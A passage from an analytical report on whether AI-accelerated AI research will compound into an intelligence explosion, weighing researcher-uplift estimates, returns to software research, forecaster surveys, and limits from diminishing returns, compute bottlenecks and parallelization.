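| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 2.5 times | 5.3 times |
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Experiment compute is twice its trend | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
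| Ideas are 20% harder to find | 2.5 times | 9.8 times |

An estimate that can be anywhere from 1.3 to 16 needs an independent check. Cotra finds one in reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models speed them up by a factor of about 12. Staff had earlier reported a median factor of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released about two months later. This rise looks like what compounding would produce, but the figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already criticized Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it arrived at the figure of 4.

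Tadepalli tests such numbers by working out what else they would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI put a similar question to its own staff, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep the newest models. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. But the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, so the 1.3 leaves out any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided. The true speed-up is probably higher, as Tadepalli expects, but it would have to be much higher to reach 10.

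Someone at METR (2026) had used a different conversion in July, guessing that Anthropic's overall research and development would double in speed once researcher uplift reached about 3.5. Greenblatt's weights give almost the same result for algorithmic progress alone, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.0. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because she also requires algorithmic progress to make up for training compute, which AI doesn't speed up, and for the ideas already used.

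### From a tenfold uplift to superintelligence

The second half of Cotra's argument is in her subtitle, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". At a tenfold uplift, researchers do a year's worth of their old work in about five weeks. They produce better models sooner, and those models raise the uplift again, so the next ones arrive sooner still. Linch describes the same path as a twofold speed-up this year that may become fourfold, then eightfold.

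If AI progress held steady at twice the old rate, the next 18 months would bring what used to take three years. If it started at twice the old rate and doubled every six months, the same 18 months would bring seven years of progress, and the following six months another eight. A single measured doubling is consistent with both. Linch argues that nobody has a strong reason to think the speed-up will stop, but projecting a rise from two to four to eight times the old rate assumes that it won't.

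Tom Davidson of Forethought examines the extrapolation more carefully in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He splits the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the first stage looks much stronger given the Anthropic evidence. The models' scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress over the period, and he would have expected a rise of that size to supply far less extra labour.

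Davidson changes his mind only slightly on the second stage. Because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, he thinks one can reject the most extreme bottleneck view, that extra labour barely helps. The evidence does not test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that compute shortages will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. On the third stage, he takes METR's view that causes other than AI contributed to the faster progress of late 2025 as a sign that a given amount of research effort produces slightly more progress than he had thought.

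Davidson points out that anyone who accepts the speed-up has to believe more strongly in at least one of the stages, unless inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Tadepalli thinks such inputs did grow faster. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "could still go either way".

Cotra's extrapolation also depends on skill at AI research carrying over to everything else. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every task as two milestones in the same progression. Tadepalli replies that people with longer timelines dispute this link. They expect progress between the two milestones to be slowed by the need for data from fields outside AI research, and METR's findings concern only progress toward the first. A compounding loop could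 therefore be real and still stop short of superintelligence, or take much longer than a year to get there.

He also points out that Google DeepMind had largely caught up with its competitors by November 2026, though its public models had trailed badly six months earlier. If AI uplift now largely determined who was ahead, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled away. This evidence is suggestive at most, because DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

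Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of AI forecasts, objects to the chain as a whole. He argues that delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the process around it and making progress faster are all different things, and that an explosion is further off still. He points to software engineering, where many teams have AI write nearly all their code and ship moderately faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. His argument is strongest against the self-reported uplifts and weaker against the benchmark scores, which measure the models rather than the effort of the people who built them.

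### Whether software research can sustain itself

Cotra's forecast requires a loop gain above 1, but the loop gain can't be inferred from the doubling at Anthropic. Before the recent speed-up, Forethought tried to estimate it from historical data. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for effort.

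The comparison gives a "return" to software research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the return is 1.5 and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling cumulative effort then makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many automated researchers. The next doubling takes only twice as much work, so they finish it sooner and progress accelerates. With a return of 0.5, each doubling yields only 1.4 times as many researchers, so the next one takes longer and progress slows.

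Eth and Davidson find that software has likely improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the return above 1. They therefore think the first systems able to automate AI development fully could create dramatically better ones within months, even with no new chips. They name the fixed supply of computing power as one of two major obstacles. Computing power also complicates their estimate, because researchers had more and more of it for experiments over the years that supplied the data. A calculation that counts only researchers may therefore overstate their contribution by including progress that the added chips made possible.

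Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It estimates the return on capability, which it derives from METR's time horizons, at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both returns exceed 1, and they do in 49% of the paper's simulations.

The 1.07 is only just above the threshold, so the effect would be small at first. If it were the lower of the two returns in the long run, a doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by about 5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from one input, the speed at which algorithms have become more efficient, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of values for this input and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.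 The 49% is the chance that the loop gets past the obstacles in the model, which leaves out others, such as limits on training and experiment compute.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from AI that can replace every human researcher at a company. They call their conclusion an "intermediate view" between dismissing a software intelligence explosion and expecting extremely rapid and prolonged gains. They expect a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI systems overtake the best humans across much of science and engineering, but they say that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence the results.

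The AI Futures Project ran Davidson's simpler "toy" model on the new evidence. The model predicts superintelligence in about a year, close to Cotra's extrapolation, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. On Tadepalli's figures, the chance that they can is roughly 50%.

### Loops that run through several technologies

Software does not have to pass the threshold alone. In the network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, described in the previous section, gains in other sectors can make up the shortfall. The effect appears even with only two technologies.

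Suppose a 10% gain in software leads to a further 7% gain in software and a 3% gain in chips, because better software helps engineers design chips. Suppose also that a 10% gain in chips leads to a further 5% gain in chips and a 6% gain in software, because researchers can run more experiments. The loop gains are 0.7 for software alone and 0.5 for chips alone. Both are below the threshold of 1, so improvement in either one alone would die out. The combined loop passes the threshold if the product of the two cross-effects (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18) exceeds the product of the two loops' shortfalls from 1 (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). Here it does, and after a few rounds, each round's gains are about 4% larger than the last. If a 10% gain in chips led to only a 4% gain in software, the product of the cross-effects would be 0.12 and the combined loop would die out.

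This makes compounding easier to reach than an analysis of software alone suggests, and the effects could extend beyond the AI industry. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* raises the possibility that such loops will speed up social change by a factor of 10 or even 100.

A round of improvement that includes new chips takes years, so a combined loop gain of 1.04 would mean growth of 4% over those years. Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed in his model because he thinks new chips are unlikely to enter the loop on the short timescales that worry people. The multi-technology model therefore supports the claim that AI progress could eventually feed on itself across the economy much better than it supports the claim that superintelligence will arrive in 2027.

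### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters had not expected a doubling by now. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, surveyed 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) on the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The study defined this as effective compute growing at least as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

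Both groups then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts put the chance above 50% only when they imagined that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The medians are a rough guide to opinion, because there were 18 participants and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. A twofold speed-up at one company would not settle the question either way.

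In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

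Their methods give different dates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. When they keep only the runs of their model that match the measured speed-up of 1.7, the median is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of just 1.2 in May 2026 makes the median later. A straight-line projection of the recent pace, with no further acceleration, gives a date by the end of 2027, and an exponential projection of the staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 without compounding, so its arrival alone would not prove that compounding had begun. The model gave the measured result a probability of less than 4%, which could also mean that the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly looked for faults in the model.

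Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he was surprised mainly by other people's surprise at the speed-up. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing one for months, he notes, and Anthropic had estimated it at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders missed the acceleration because they saw only released models, and that it is clearer when unreleased models are included. But he is less confident about dates than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

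Benjamin Todd had looked for compounding before METR's assessment, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and concluded that it was "too early to tell" whether it had begun. Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but Todd thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run. He accepted Greenblatt's estimate that AI was then making researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain Mythos. He thought existing trends would lead to something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could cut this to one or two. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Todd was projecting from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research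 by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

Cotra has repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, though the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Repeated underestimates are a reason to take fast scenarios seriously, but they are weaker evidence of compounding, because a forecaster who underestimates a steady exponential will also guess too low every year.

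## The case that AI tools give a large gain that levels off

Some people who build AI models agree that AI tools speed up their work but expect the speed-up to fade. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, named this view in his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that self-improvement can run away only if models keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions. He expects AI to bring socially destabilising changes within a few years, but thinks that in hindsight progress will look "more linear than exponential".

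### Where the loop loses force

Lambert mainly argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed set of text. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also points out that automated searches for model designs held a similar promise and attracted immense hype during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job.

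Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 that supports the case for levelling off. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Anthropic, which found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both results can be true, since making a good single decision is easier than recognising that a whole project should start again.

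Lambert also expects little from adding more agents. A researcher gains a great deal from running three or four at once, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, limits the speed-up to 1/((1 − p) + p/n) when a share p of a job can run in parallel on n workers. With p at 95%, ten agents make the job 6.9 times as fast, a hundred 16.8 times, and a thousand only 19.6 times. Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, is similarly sceptical of agent swarms in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026).

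The remaining 5% need not stay fixed, however. If a better model automated half of it, the ceiling would rise from 20 times to 40. Lambert answers that AI managers will soon struggle, as human managers do, to find enough useful work for their agents. His last source of friction, which he considers minor, is that people will still decide who gets the chips and the money.

Even a real feedback loop can add very little. A post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a case where the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would then improve only twice as fast as one with 1,000, and growth would be barely faster than linear. The post calls such diminishing returns plausible because they occur in chess. This is an argument from analogy, but so is much of the opposing case. In *Against the singularity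 hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an explosion rest on "undersupported growth assumptions".

Lambert forecasts that progress will look linear but does not say on which scale, so evidence can test only his prediction that the pace will not keep rising.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. Smith summarises the evidence in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026): in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short stretches of the research process, each rise in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but he wrote in September 2026, before METR reported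 that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough calibration leaves a smaller gap. They put the growth of both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs at about threefold a year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Past data suggest doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research productivity in turn, which requires a productivity gain of roughly 15% per point.

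Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI uplift rose from a factor of 1 to a factor of 4 over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, and the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of 4 is very likely too high. By their arithmetic, an uplift of 1.3 to 1.6 would produce the gap Naam describes. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2, so that range is plausible if they somewhat overstated their gains.

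Both estimates are less reliable for predicting what comes next, because an average over 16 points hides any recent rise in the return per point. Suppose the first eight points raised uplift only to 1.3 and the next eight raised it to 4. The average would still be 9% a point, but the recent figure would be 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return per point has been rising.

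### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a mechanism for the levelling off. They compare an algorithm to a tree whose apples are possible improvements. A human can reach every apple but picks slowly. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ·e^(−h·H − a·A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−h·H)

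where λ is the share within the robot's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones.

Suppose the robot can reach 60% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as a human for the same money (h = 0.1 and a = 1 per million dollars). The table shows the share of apples still on the tree.

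| Total spending | Humans only | Agents only | Agents first, then humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | 62% | 62% |
| $2.6 million | 77% | 44% | 44% |
| $5 million | 61% | 40% | 35% |
| $10 million | 37% | 40% | 21% |
| $20 million | 14% | 40% | 8% |

The agents make faster progress at first but stop with 40% of the work remaining, and humans overtake them after about $9 million of spending. The best plan is to spend the first $2.6 million on agents and everything after that on people. The agents then do what would have cost $8.1 million in human work, which saves $5.5 million. After that, each additional million spent on people removes 9.5% of the remaining work, just as it would have without the agents, so the agents move the project forward without changing its later rate of progress.

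In the apple-picking model, running the same agents again achieves little. The first $2.6 million clears 56% of the tree, and a second $2.6 million clears only another 4%. Two projects that have made equal progress can have very different prospects, because agents may already have made the easy improvements in one of them. In the Jones model, by contrast, a single number describes the state of technology, and it does not matter who made the earlier discoveries.

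Cunningham and Shetty find this pattern in evidence from early 2026. Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training code for a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed them, but many were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible, people devised a new training method, Muon, that cut the time by 21%. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because Muon came early, when training still took half an hour and more improvements were left to find.

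From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but would then stall until a better model or harness arrived. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom they quote, described a similar pattern in mathematics. AI had helped solve 50-odd of the problems left by Paul Erdős, about 600 were still unsolved, and Tao thought the next big advance in models might add "a few more".

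The next advance went much further. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on an AI that took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, because there too models can practise on problems with checkable answers. The apple-picking model can represent this advance as a taller robot, but then a stall in one generation of agents is little evidence of how far the next will reach.

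Cunningham and Shetty therefore add a version in which the robot eats the apples and grows. Suppose 100 apples add 10 centimetres to its reach. If the next 10 centimetres of tree hold 120 apples, the robot grows by 12 centimetres and the process speeds up. If they hold 80, it grows by 8 centimetres and the process dies out. Whether the gain from AI tools levels off depends on how many improvements lie just above the current model's reach, which nobody has measured well.

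The model also leaves out ways the gains could last longer. It counts only the work agents do alone, not the help they give people, and assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements. Under the model, a company should stop increasing its spending on agents once the easy improvements are gone, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. New AI models arrived during those months, so this growth doesn't refute the model, but OpenAI evidently did not think the returns had run out.

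### Chips, compilers and machine tools

Tools have long helped make their successors, usually without runaway improvement. A lathe cuts the screws that guide other lathes, but it copies its errors into them, so a machinist has to find and correct those errors to make a more accurate lathe.

Compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into instructions for a chip, come closer to literal self-improvement because many of them compile their own code. Suppose engineers add an optimization to a compiler that makes every program it compiles 10% faster. When it compiles itself, it becomes 10% faster too. Repeating the step changes nothing, because the compiler applies the same optimizations to the same code. The standard build of GCC, a widely used compiler, relies on this by compiling GCC several times and checking that the last two versions match. A faster compiler saves engineers time,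 but they still have to come up with new optimizations themselves.

Chips are the strongest precedent, since engineers design each generation with software that runs on the last. According to Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, Naam used this example to argue that machines designing machines would be less of a break with the past than it sounds. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper put the decline in research productivity at 6.8% a year. The growth rate stayed constant only because the industry kept adding researchers fast enough to offset that decline.

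Chip density grew by about 35% a year (continuously compounded) while research effort grew by 6.8%. In the Jones model, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.8, which is a strong feedback loop but still below 1. If the number of researchers had stayed at its initial level, the model implies that density would have risen about 2,000-fold in 50 years instead of more than 30-million-fold, and would have been doubling only about every nine years by the end.

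Whether this counts as declining productivity depends on the measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips are now 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first, and needing about 25 times as many researchers to do that seems unsurprising. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and write that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether progress compounds.

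Bloom and colleagues find the same decline in research productivity across the American economy as a whole, where new products appear all the time, so new technologies have not prevented it. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

Runaway loops have been rare. In *Fund UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes cycles in which one tool helps improve another, which helps improve a third, until the chain returns to the first. He writes that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the world's rate of economic growth.

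### When the tool supplies the researchers

The obvious reply is that chips made human engineers more productive but didn't do the research, so the industry still had to hire 18 times as many engineers. An AI that can do research supplies the extra effort, and every improvement makes that effort cheaper.

The chip figures support this reply better than they support the sceptics. Research effort had to grow only about a fifth as fast as chip density to keep Moore's law going. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and their number had grown as fast as density, effort would have grown about five times as fast as necessary and progress would have accelerated. The history of semiconductors is therefore much weaker evidence about tools that replace researchers than about tools that assist them.

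AI algorithms are a harder case than chips, because research inputs have had to grow much faster relative to the results. Suppose research effort combines AI labour with everything else, such as human judgement and experiments, and that AI labour grows in step with algorithmic efficiency while the rest stays fixed. The loop then sustains itself if AI labour's weight in research exceeds the growth rate of past research effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency. For chips, that ratio was about 0.2. For AI, with inputs tripling every year, it depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one accepts:

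- If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, AI labour needs a weight of about 0.5.
- If it has grown threefold, AI labour needs a weight of 1, so even full automation only just reaches the threshold.
- If it has grown 2.5-fold, full automation falls short.

Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates at each of these values. Forethought's researchers, who make the strongest version of the reply, are similarly uncertain. They give about a 50% chance that, once AI research is automated, better software alone would sustain accelerating progress.

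The reply is also open to Tadepalli's objection that more copies of an AI cannot make up for abilities it lacks. It is therefore strongest for a future in which AI does nearly all of the research, and applies much less to the period when people still choose the problems and judge the results.

### What levelling off would look like

If this view is right, AI tools bring a sudden jump or a period of faster progress, after which progress returns to its old rate. A company that makes two years' worth of progress in one year and then slows to its earlier pace stays one year ahead of where it would have been. On a logarithmic chart, its new trend line runs above the old one and parallel to it.

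Cunningham and Shetty expect a new burst with each more capable model, but companies release models and update harnesses so often that the bursts may blur into a smooth curve. A series of one-time gains could then look like a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. A company could tell the two apart by giving successive models the same budget to improve the same kind of code and checking whether each finds more improvements than its predecessor. It would also have to record what earlier agents had changed, because a new model will find less to improve in code that an older one has already worked on.

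The old rate of progress isn't guaranteed either, since it depended on rapid growth in staff and chips. Naam warns in a heading of *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. If research inputs other than AI labour slowed from tripling every year to doubling, AI would have to multiply research productivity by 1.5 every year to maintain the old rate. Uplift could then keep rising while the models improved no faster than before.

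A single fast year is consistent with this view. Lambert predicted that 2026 would "feel like a huge step", and an S-shaped curve looks exponential for its first half. The view would become doubtful if progress kept speeding up over several generations of models while staff and computing power grew no faster than they used to.

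## The case that compute and other scarce inputs set the pace

Even if each generation of AI tools were much better than the last, progress could slow because research needs things the tools don't supply: chips to run experiments on, time for training runs to finish, data, and someone to judge the results. On this view, the scarcest of these inputs eventually sets the speed of AI research.

### Amdahl's law

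Amdahl's law applies to any job that tools speed up only in part, not just to work split among many agents. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 80 of writing code and analysing results, and 20 of waiting for training runs. If AI tools do the 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. If they do it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days. Even if they do it instantly, the 20 days of waiting remain, so the project can be at most 5 times as fast.

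The feedback weakens as the tools get better, as it does when AI can improve only part of an algorithm. Making the tools 1% faster speeds up the project by about 0.8% at the start, but by less than 0.3% once they are ten times as fast.

The law treats the 20 days as fixed, but a team might redesign its experiments to spend less time waiting. How much waiting it can cut depends on how well research labour can replace computing power.

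### Can researchers replace computing power?

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses 2% more compute per researcher. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

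The table shows how research output changes when a laboratory gets far more research labour but no more experimental compute. The two inputs have equal weight, and the original output is set at 1.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
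| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. Even when inputs are complements, a large one-time gain is possible if compute has a small weight. With a σ of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 for compute, unlimited labour would raise output tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for a company with automated research and a fixed stock of chips. If labour and compute are substitutes (σ > 1), growth explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, where φ is the exponent in the Jones model and λ describes duplicated effort. If σ = 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight before it is added to φ. If labour and compute are complements (σ < 1), the extra labour doesn't affect the condition, so φ alone must exceed 1.

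For example, if φ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, the total is 1.1 for substitutes, 0.85 when σ is 1 and the weights are equal, and 0.6 for complements. The same automated laboratory accelerates in the first case and slows in the other two. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became far cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from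 zero, which would mean the inputs are perfect complements.

Both estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations. A simplified case shows how they can differ so much. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. That looks like strong substitution of compute for researchers. But if the company's largest models have also grown 100-fold, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company has kept running as many experiments per researcher despite the higher price, which is what we would expect if researchers could not do without them.

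The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong. The baseline estimate of σ is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. It dropped to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu used another method.

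### Gains that appear only at scale

Which version is right depends largely on whether a company can learn what it needs from small experiments. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson calls this a crux in the debate about a software intelligence explosion.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test brought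 the total to about 76 times, leaving a 290-fold gap.

Gundlach and colleagues closed much of the gap by varying the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extended the curves to 2023 training budgets, the switch to an early form of Transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger models, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

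If this pattern continues, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress in two ways. A given discovery would be worth less, and researchers would be less likely to notice it, because a design that is transformative at full size can look ordinary in a small test. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* makes a historical version of this argument. It notes that many essential ideas circulated long before anyone put them into practice, and suggests that researchers would have found the rest sooner with more computing power and data.

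The factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms weaken the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. Forethought's estimate of the return to software research depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. If companies kept enlarging their training runs while that growth was measured, part of it came from the extra scale, which a company with a fixed stock of chips would not have. Davidson guesses that companies compare each model with the previous year's algorithms, so the measured growth includes the effect of only one year of scaling.

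He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model, and finds that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the 2026 model's compute to match it. When the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

That correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, and the return falls by the same proportion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Reducing these by a quarter gives 0.9 to 1.4, which puts the low end below the threshold of 1. The true correction might be much smaller or larger, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would show its size.

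### Research that has to happen in order

More chips would not remove every limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams doing identical work make only one discovery between them. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

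AI research has the same problem. Training a model involves a long series of calculations, many of which depend on earlier results. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to shorten each one. It also has to coordinate its AI researchers so they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's teams of agents as an example. In his model, research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means to use them all at once.

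Suppose the number of AI agents a company runs doubles every quarter, while the number it can usefully coordinate grows by 50% a quarter. If the two numbers start out equal, a year later the company has 16 times as many agents but can usefully coordinate only about 5 times as many.

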